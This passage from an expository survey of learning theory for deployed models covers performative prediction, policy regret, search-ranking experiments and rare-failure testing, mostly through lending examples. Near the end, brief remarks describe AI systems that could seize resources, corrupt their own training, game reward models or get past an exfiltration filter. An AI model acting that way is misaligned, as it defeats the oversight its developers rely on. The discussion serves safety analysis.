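If f passes the tests c = p and c = h(x), the middle term averages zero. The alternative's risk then exceeds f's by the average of (p − h)², so the lender has no reason to switch. Perdomo proves a version that allows small errors for yes-or-no outcomes. Unlike the retraining theorem, this result does not require smooth or weak feedback.

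### A calibrated model that explains nothing

Perdomo's second theorem shows that this can be worth very little. Suppose the lender knows nothing about its applicants and its predictions are almost self-fulfilling: announcing a repayment probability p leads to a true probability of p + 0.01 if p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 if p is higher.

Suppose half of all borrowers repay. A model that predicts 50% half the time and very slightly more the other half passes every continuous test. But its squared error is ¼, which equals the variance of the outcomes, so it explains none of that variance.

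If the lender predicted 100% instead, 99% of borrowers would repay, and the squared error would be 0.01. Predicting 0% would be just as accurate, because 99% would default. The calibrated model's risk of ¼ is almost the worst that any fixed prediction can have here (the exact maximum is 0.2501, at a prediction of 49%), and no test on the model's own data shows this.

Ordinary retraining leads to the same outcome. A lender that starts by predicting 100% sees 99% of its loans repaid and lowers its prediction to 99%. It then sees 98% repaid, and so on. After fifty rounds it predicts 50%, then alternates between 51% and 50%. Each update improves the fit to the latest data, but the performative risk rises from 0.01 to 0.25 and half the borrowers end up defaulting.

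Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such a setting has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them. Accuracy alone does not determine which way to steer them, since predictions of 0% and 100% have the same risk but very different consequences for borrowers.

### Policy regret

Regret has the same limitation as stability. It compares the learner with other rules on the sequence that occurred, not on the sequence that another rule would have produced. The lender that predicts 50% has no regret, because 50% is the best fixed prediction for data in which half the borrowers repay.

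*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes how an algorithm could exploit the way regret is measured. Suppose that after one particular action, the opponent always gives every option the maximum loss in the next round. An algorithm that keeps choosing this action has almost no regret, because the alternatives it is compared with look just as bad.

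They therefore define policy regret as

(the learner's total loss) − (the lowest total loss that any fixed rule would have had if the learner had used it from the start)

so that the second term includes everyone's reactions to the other rule. For the lender that predicts 50%, policy regret is 0.24 per round, the difference between 0.25 and 0.01. If the opponent ignores the learner's past choices, the two kinds of regret are the same.

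*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an algorithm with low policy regret also has low ordinary regret. The earlier example with branch write-offs shows that it need not, so a lender has to choose which of the two to keep low. Always predicting 20, the stable prediction, gives the lender no ordinary regret but a policy regret of 4 per round. Always predicting 16, the optimal prediction, eliminates policy regret, but write-offs then average 18, so the ordinary regret is (18 − 16)² = 4 per round.

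No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the lender must choose between a strict rule and a lenient one, and customers dislike one of them. If the lender uses that rule in the first round, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. If it starts with the other rule, it never loses anything. One of the two rules has at least a 50% chance of being the lender's first choice. If customers dislike that rule, the expected policy regret is at least about half the number of rounds. Ordinary regret is zero, because nothing the lender does after the first round changes its losses.

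Policy regret can be kept small if the opponent's memory is limited, meaning that losses depend only on the current choice and the last m choices. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary low-regret algorithm and make it keep each choice for a batch of τ rounds. Only the first m rounds of a batch can reflect the previous choice, and the rest show how people respond to the current one. If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret after T rounds is at most

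τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the second term, which comes from the rounds affected by earlier choices, but leave fewer batches to learn from.

The algorithm must also evaluate each rule only by the losses it had while in use. Multiplicative weights, as described above, scores all 100 scorecards on every applicant, including the 99 that the lender did not follow. This assumes that the outcome would have been the same whichever scorecard the lender followed. Bandit algorithms, which use only the loss of the chosen option, avoid this assumption but learn more slowly.

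With two rules, a memory of one round and a total of one million rounds, the bound of Arora and colleagues limits policy regret to 4.3 percentage points per round, using batches of 47 rounds. The bandit algorithm's ordinary regret is at most 0.3 points per round. Over T rounds, total policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. For a lender, a round may have to last a month or longer because borrowers need time to react. With monthly rounds, ten years contain only 120 rounds, and the bound is 86 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

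### Late and missing outcomes

All these methods learn from outcomes, and most need each outcome before making the next prediction. Gibbs and Candès name delayed outcomes as an open problem for their method. A stock's volatility is known within a day, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid.

Waiting for outcomes loosens the regret bound. Suppose each outcome arrives 1,000 applications late. The lender can run 1,001 copies of multiplicative weights and let them take turns, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last case before its next one. But each copy learns from only one application in 1,001, so the total regret bound grows by a factor of √1,001, or about 32. With 100 rules, the bound is 4.8 points per round after a million applications and 48 points after 10,000.

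A learner never sees some outcomes, such as how a rejected applicant would have done if accepted. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies learners that get only partial feedback. It obtains long-run coverage by designing a loss for which low regret does imply coverage.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that the learner is never told whether its predictions were right. In each round it either predicts or abstains and requests the correct answer. The learner could, for example, be a cheap automatic monitor for a language model, where abstaining means passing a difficult input to a person.

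The algorithm requests the answer in a randomly chosen share T^(−1/3) of the T rounds, or 4.6% of 10,000 rounds and 1% of a million. After each answer, it calculates how every possible width for its prediction sets would have done, and gives the result more weight to make up for the rounds without a request. It then updates the widths with a form of multiplicative weights. With 100 possible widths and a coverage target of 95%, the regret theorem guarantees expected coverage of about 70% over 10,000 rounds and 90% over a million, counting each request as a miss.

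This guarantee assumes that the opponent fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it does not cover people who react to the predictions. A lender asking for the correct answer would also have to make the loan regardless of the model's prediction and wait for it to fall due.

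## What must a theory of deployed systems add?

The table compares the main results so far by who chooses the data, what the theorem assumes and what it promises.

| Result | Who chooses the data | Main assumptions | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out and PAC bounds | Chance | Independent draws from one fixed distribution | Average error close to the measured error, or to the lowest in the class |
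| Importance weighting | Chance, with a new mix of inputs | Same relation between input and label; every new kind of input also occurs in the old data | An estimate of the error on the new mix |
| PQ learning | Anyone, as far as inputs are concerned | One rule in the class labels all old and new cases correctly | Few errors on the new cases that the model accepts, few refusals of cases like the old ones |
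| Strategic classification | People who want a better decision | Known costs or possible moves; training data from before any gaming | Error close to the lowest possible under gaming |
| Robust learning | An attacker who alters random cases | Known set of possible alterations | Low average error under the worst alteration |
| Retraining under weak feedback | The deployed model | Weak, smooth response; strongly convex loss | Convergence to a stable model |
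| Stable mixtures | The deployed models | A low-regret learner that sees the outcomes | No fixed model does better on the data that the mixture produces |
| Multiplicative weights | Anyone | The learner sees every outcome | Few more mistakes than the best fixed rule on the same cases |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Anyone | The learner sees every outcome | Long-run coverage close to the target |

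Even results about the same lender can start from different assumptions. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that gaming research models what people want, while performative prediction assumes only that their data respond smoothly to changes in the deployed model.

Most rows cover one or two of the ways in which deployment departs from the standard theory. A lender may face all of them at once, and it can't just apply one remedy after another. In the gaming example, 400 of 1,000 applicants originally had scores of at least 0.6, and all of them would repay. Suppose the lender now sees 500 such applicants. The applications can look exactly the same whether the region has become more prosperous or 100 weaker applicants have merely raised their scores. In the first case, all 500 will repay, and importance weighting correctly predicts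 no defaults. In the second, those 100 will default, but importance weighting still predicts none. A threshold of 0.7 solves the second problem but turns away good borrowers in the first case.

The guarantees in the last three rows hold under any combination of causes. They are weaker, because they only compare the learner with fixed alternatives on the data that occurred. They also require outcomes that a lender often doesn't have. For a stronger guarantee, a theory has to include some knowledge of how people respond.

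### Can records reveal the response?

A lender may want to learn from its existing records how its predictions affect repayment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when this is possible. They assume that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it is about, for example through the interest rate, and that it doesn't change anyone's features.

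Suppose the lender's model predicts write-offs of $2 per $100 lent for each bill that an applicant has missed, and the actual write-offs are $3 per missed bill. There are many possible explanations, including these:

- Each missed bill leads to $3 of write-offs, and the prediction has no effect.
- Each missed bill leads to $2, and each predicted dollar adds 50 cents.
- Each missed bill leads to $1, and each predicted dollar adds another dollar.

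If a new model predicts only $1 per missed bill, write-offs will be $3, $2.50 or $2 per missed bill, depending on which explanation is true. All three explanations fit the old records equally well, because everyone with the same number of missed bills received the same prediction. Collecting more records under the old model would not help distinguish them.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records are enough. In the simplest, the predictions contain some randomness. If two applicants both missed two bills but one happened to receive a higher prediction, the lender can compare them and others like them.

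The second is that predictions take only a few values, such as "low risk" and "high risk", while the direct effect of the features is continuous. A jump in write-offs at the boundary between the two classes must then come from the prediction. The jump in the chance of graduating at a cutoff in Wisconsin schools, mentioned earlier, is evidence of this kind.

The third is that the deployed model is more complicated than the direct relationship. If the lender knows that missed bills have a linear direct effect on write-offs, but its model's predictions follow a curve, then any matching curve in the write-offs reveals the effect of the predictions. This argument is only as good as the lender's reason for believing the direct effect is linear, an assumption that randomness doesn't require.

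In all three situations the lender must have recorded the prediction for each applicant as well as the features and the outcome. Recording the prediction takes almost no effort at the time, but it may be impossible to reconstruct years later.

If each predicted dollar adds α dollars of write-offs, a lender that ignores this effect and trains a new model on data from the old deployment incurs an additional squared error of α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. With α = 0.5 and predictions that differ by $4, the additional error is 0.25 × 16 = 4. The additional error is zero when the new predictions equal the old ones, which is why a stable model looks fine on data from its own deployment.

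These results do not cover applicants who alter their features, or a prediction about one person that affects someone else. For example, a school with a fixed budget that helps one pupil may have less to spend on another. In such cases, or when the old predictions had none of the three properties, the lender needs to run an experiment.

Experiments have to be large to measure small effects. Suppose a higher interest rate raises the default rate from 10% to 10.5%. To estimate that difference with a 95% margin of error of half a percentage point, which is as large as the effect itself, the lender must assign about 28,000 borrowers to each rate and wait for the loans to fall due.

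### Measuring the influence of a search engine

Search engines are easier to study because people respond within seconds. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the order of search results affects what people click. This question had been central to the antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

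They measured what an earlier paper, *Performative Power* (2022), calls performative power, which is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a company could cause by choosing a different action from a given set:

performative power = max over actions a of the average of |outcome under the current action − outcome under a|

Here the actions are ways of arranging a results page, and the outcome is 1 if the user clicks the result that the search engine ranked first and 0 otherwise.

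The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each new Google search, the extension chose at random among the original page and six altered versions. Some versions swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites visited.

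Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers excluded each person's first four days and pages that the extension could not read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, more than half. On pages with a shopping box, moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by 66% when combined with the effects of advertisements and the box.

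Google's performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.27. It may be higher, because Google could make larger changes than the experiment did. The researchers contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical, but the Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom.

An experiment isn't always necessary. *Performative Power* takes its example from an existing observational study of search advertising, where moving an ad from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, or 21% of the click rate in the second position.

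Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine had ranked results by clicks, its data would therefore have supported almost any of the tested orders, which makes them all close to performatively stable. Google's own order showed signs of being better than the others, since its first result drew more clicks in the top position than other results did there. But detecting this required comparing several orders.

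The analysis assumes that an altered page does not affect how someone behaves in later searches. It measures only the immediate response, but a theory of feedback is more concerned with how users and websites would respond if Google changed its ranking permanently and they had months to adapt.

### Past models and competing models

In the stateful models described earlier, new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a good model for the transition can therefore differ from a good model for the long run. After a major event, traffic may settle within hours of a navigation app's new recommendations, but borrowers may take years to adapt. Until they do, the long-run model may be wrong about most of them.

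Other causes, such as a recession, can change the data at the same time. Farina and Perdomo cite a model in which each round's data are a mixture of a part that responds to the deployed model and a part that changes for outside reasons. Their own result is more general because it allows each round's data to depend in any way on every model the lender has deployed. A learner with low regret still produces a stable sequence, meaning that no fixed model would have had a much lower average loss on the same data. Since the data may keep changing, this result applies only to past rounds and doesn't identify which model to use next.

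Competition also makes convergence harder to guarantee. The single-lender theorem requires a contraction factor r below 1. The first theorem on retraining by several decision-makers, which Farina and Perdomo review, adds up their feedback, so the condition for n lenders with the same r becomes r√n < 1. If r is 0.3, the theorem covers 11 lenders but not 12, although each alone would converge quickly.

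A simple calculation shows how adding lenders can destabilise a market. Suppose lenders share their customers, and each lender that predicts $1 more in write-offs supervises its loans more closely, which reduces everyone's write-offs by 10 cents. All the lenders start with the same prediction and, after each round, move it halfway towards the write-offs they observe. With n lenders, each round multiplies the distance from the stable prediction by

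1 − 0.5 × (1 + 0.1n)

With 20 lenders the factor is −0.5, so the predictions overshoot but the error halves each round. With 40 lenders the factor is −1.5, and the error grows by half each round. If the lenders moved only a tenth of the way each round, the predictions would converge with 40 lenders but not with 200.

In this example the swings would grow forever. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study a similar market where the models' weights must be positive and add up to 1, which limits the swings. When the learning rates are small enough, the models converge to a stable point that is also optimal. But for any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic in some settings once the models' combined influence is large enough. Two nearly identical starting points can then lead to sequences that repeatedly come close together and move apart, so a small measurement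 error makes long-term prediction impossible. The same can happen with a single predictor that has enough influence.

This is consistent with Farina and Perdomo's result that stable mixtures exist however strong the feedback is. Their theorem requires regret per round to shrink towards zero, which a fixed learning rate does not ensure. It is also about the average over all past models, while a customer who applies today is assessed by a single model.

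*Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proposes a framework for time series that change when people act on forecasts of them, with financial markets as the main example. It distinguishes a model's historical risk, its error when no one trades on its forecasts, from its deployment risk, its error once traders do. Historical data cannot determine the deployment risk because they contain no trades based on the model, and therefore no information about how the market reacts to such trades.

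The ranking of models can also reverse. In one of Schmitt's examples, a signal H has mean 0 and variance 1, and the price equals H plus noise. One model forecasts H and a cautious one forecasts 0.25H. When traders act on a forecast, their trades push the price the other way, and this effect grows as more of them use the model. The table gives each model's mean squared error in the market that its own use creates.

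| Adoption of the model | Error of the full forecast | Error of the cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (historical data) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The full forecast is clearly better on historical data, but at full adoption its error is about five times that of the cautious one. Schmitt compares this to August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies ran into trouble at the same time. His models are deliberately simple, and we can learn little about any real market from their numbers. His positive result also covers only linear feedback over a short period, which traders can estimate by randomly varying some of their trades.

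### Errors too rare to test for

A theory of deployed systems must also cover errors that are rare but severe. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% at about p = 0.03%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. In a service with 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean about 30,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the average is at most one a day, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure, and the bound would apply only if the cases in deployment resembled the tests.

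Average loss can be just as hard to estimate. If one use in 100,000 causes $10 million of damage, the average damage is $100 per use. But 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of including no such case, and then the measured damage is zero. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't help, because it applies to losses with a known upper limit and its margin grows in proportion to that limit.

Developers can lower the upper limit on failures if they know which cases to test. Suppose all failures occur in one type of case that makes up a thousandth of all uses. Then 10,000 tests of that type without a failure reduce the limit from 30,000 failures a day to 30, but the calculation is wrong if failures also occur elsewhere. Developers can also search for failures with deliberate attacks, which often find more than random tests do, but an unsuccessful search gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

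Whether this matters depends on how much harm a few errors can do. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The developer can then let the model make mistakes and correct them by continued training, if the training objective is good. In a high-stakes setting, serious harm can occur before anyone can retrain the model. Christiano is concerned about AI systems that could quickly take control of resources or corrupt their own training process.

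The same distinction applies to the regret bounds. In the earlier example, the limit was about 152 more mistakes than the best scorecard makes. If each mistake costs $10,000, the extra cost is at most about $1.5 million, which a large lender can bear. But that limit would not protect a lender that a single mistake could bankrupt.

One objection is that people can only correct mistakes they can see, and a lender never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. Retraining can also make things worse while every update looks like an improvement, as in the earlier example where half the borrowers ended up defaulting. So even when the stakes are low, a system still needs the right data and the right objective.

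The stakes should also be judged across all the decisions a model makes before its developer can retrain it. There may be millions of these, and copies of a model share its errors. If the service with 30,000 failures a day takes a month to notice them, 900,000 people will have experienced one. A loan decision may therefore be low-stakes at a bank that notices defaults quickly but high-stakes for a whole banking system that uses one model.

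A bank can also turn some high-stakes decisions into low-stakes ones by capping the size of a loan, delaying payment or requiring a second person's approval. A model's safety therefore depends partly on the safeguards around it, so a theory has to include them.

### Why accuracy is not enough as a goal

On a fixed distribution, a more accurate model is usually more useful, but accuracy becomes a poor goal when a company can raise it by steering people to behave as predicted. Accuracy can also fall because a prediction was put to good use, as in the earlier example of hospital staff who prevent a predicted return to hospital. The same happens when school districts give extra help to pupils with a low predicted chance of graduating, and the help works.

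Suppose each pupil in a group has a 30% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it. The model predicts 30%, and the school helps them. The expected squared error of the predictions is 0.8 × 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.41. Without help it would have been 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A district that judged the programme by the accuracy of its predictions would cancel it. If the district instead retrained the model on the new outcomes, the model would predict 80%, and the school would stop helping the pupils because they no longer seemed to need it.

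The district should predict each pupil's chance of graduating with help and without it, and can then offer help where the difference justifies the cost. Each prediction should still be accurate, but its purpose is now to inform that choice. Estimating both chances requires the kind of randomness or experiment described above.

Clicks can't provide the goal either. In search results, if the top position itself attracts clicks, a model can correctly predict that people will click whatever it puts there, but its accuracy doesn't show whether they found what they wanted.

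Once a company can influence outcomes, somebody has to decide which outcomes are better and for whom. A lender might compare profits with the number of defaults, and look separately at the groups that bear the costs. Standard learning theory can leave out such choices because it assumes the model has no effect on who repays. Writing down a goal isn't enough, since any measurable goal can be gamed, as with the reward models for language models. A less ambitious option is to set limits. For example, a lender could require that no group's default rate be more than one percentage point higher than the rate among similar borrowers to whom it doesn't apply the model.

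### Making deployment fit the theory

Instead of extending the theory, a company can try to make its deployment satisfy the old assumptions. Schmitt gives a bound that shows when this works. The gap between deployment risk and historical risk is at most

L × the average of (κ × size of the action)

where L is the most the loss can change when the outcome moves by one unit, and κ limits how far one unit of action moves the distribution of outcomes. If the actions are small or people hardly react to them, a test on historical data is nearly correct. A complicated model with little money behind it may be safe to judge in this way, while a simple one that controls a large share of a market may not be.

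A company can reduce the gap by limiting a model's influence. The earlier lender had a feedback strength of 1.2, and its predictions grew without limit. If it raises interest rates by only half as much for each increase in predicted write-offs, the feedback strength falls to 0.6 and write-offs settle at $25. But the lender then collects less interest from the riskiest borrowers, who cause the largest losses. If the predictions have no influence on interest rates, the historical test is exactly right, but the lender can't use the predictions to set rates.

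Randomised data collection keeps some of the data independent of the model's choices, but it means that a lender deliberately makes some bad loans or that users receive worse service. These harms can end an experiment early. An experiment on the search engine Bing, part of the Commission's antitrust investigation, stopped after one week because the altered results were noticeably worse for users. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes in their search experiment small partly for this reason.

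A comparison group that the model's predictions don't affect helps separate the model's effect from outside changes. Suppose a lender charges its lowest interest rate in a few branches, whatever the model predicts. In a recession, write-offs rise from $10 to $11 per $100 in those branches and from $20 to $22 in the others. The lender can attribute $1 of the $2 increase to the recession directly and the other $1 to feedback. This comparison fails if borrowers from the other branches start going to the low-rate ones. Keeping a comparison group can also be unfair to the people in it, such as pupils who don't receive help that would have worked. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that collecting data on the response to many different models could be very expensive or even unethical.

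Releasing a model slowly limits the damage from early mistakes and provides more realistic tests. If 1% of a service's 100 million daily uses go to a new model, three days without a failure show that the failure rate is at most about one in a million. That could still mean 100 failures a day after full release, but this is far fewer than 30,000. But a small trial can mislead, because feedback may depend on scale. In Schmitt's example, a trial at 10% adoption would have favoured the full forecast, which is by far the worse choice at 100%.

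All these measures rely on the restrictions holding. *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety* argues that enforcing the assumptions of machine learning is an important topic for safety research, because nobody fully understands what happens when they fail. Researchers usually enforce the i.i.d. assumption simply by splitting a fixed dataset at random, so the assumption rarely fails in their experiments. The post recommends building test environments in which assumptions can break, to study the failures and the methods meant to prevent them.

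Krueger and colleagues give a small example in their steering experiments. They set their training methods to ignore future rewards, but selection among copies of the programs undid this restriction without anyone intending it.

An enforced restriction also needs its own guarantee. If a company relies on a filter to keep a model from sending information outside its network, 10,000 successful tests of the filter still leave a possible failure rate of 0.03%, as before. The filter may be easier to check than the model because a programmer can specify what it has to block. But if a capable system gains something by getting past the filter, its outputs are not random test cases, so the company has to treat the system as an adversary.

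### Is a general theory possible?

There is a case for giving up on a general theory. The impossibility theorems for changing inputs show that some assumption about the new data is always necessary, and the right assumption depends on the application. A distribution map can represent almost anything, including gaming, attacks and changes in who applies, so by itself it doesn't predict what will happen when a lender changes its threshold.

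In the bank lending models in the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues, the effect of an approval threshold depends on how applicants respond to it. Suppose again that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the lender approves those of at least 0.6, so that 40% qualify at first. If applicants deliberately raise their scores by up to 0.1, those who started between 0.5 and 0.6 can now qualify, and the approval rate rises to 50%. In another model, rejected applicants copy the details of a randomly chosen person. Of the 60% whom the lender rejected, 40% then qualify, however low their original scores, which raises the approval rate to 64%. A lender that doesn't know how applicants will respond can't choose a good threshold from theory alone.

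On this view, researchers should build separate models for lending, policing, search and medicine, and test each against data from its own field. The Nairobi study did this for phone-based credit scores by measuring how hard each behaviour was to change. Researchers can't apply its estimates to another country or another kind of data without new measurements.

However, some results hold without knowing the mechanism. Stable mixtures and long-run coverage are possible however people respond, though both are weak guarantees. The method of learning about a response by randomising is also the same in every field, although the answers differ. A general theory could therefore specify how much randomisation a lender needs, how long it has to wait and how far it can rely on the result when it changes its model again. The lender would still have to measure the response itself, as a structural engineer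 relies on tests for the strength of a material.
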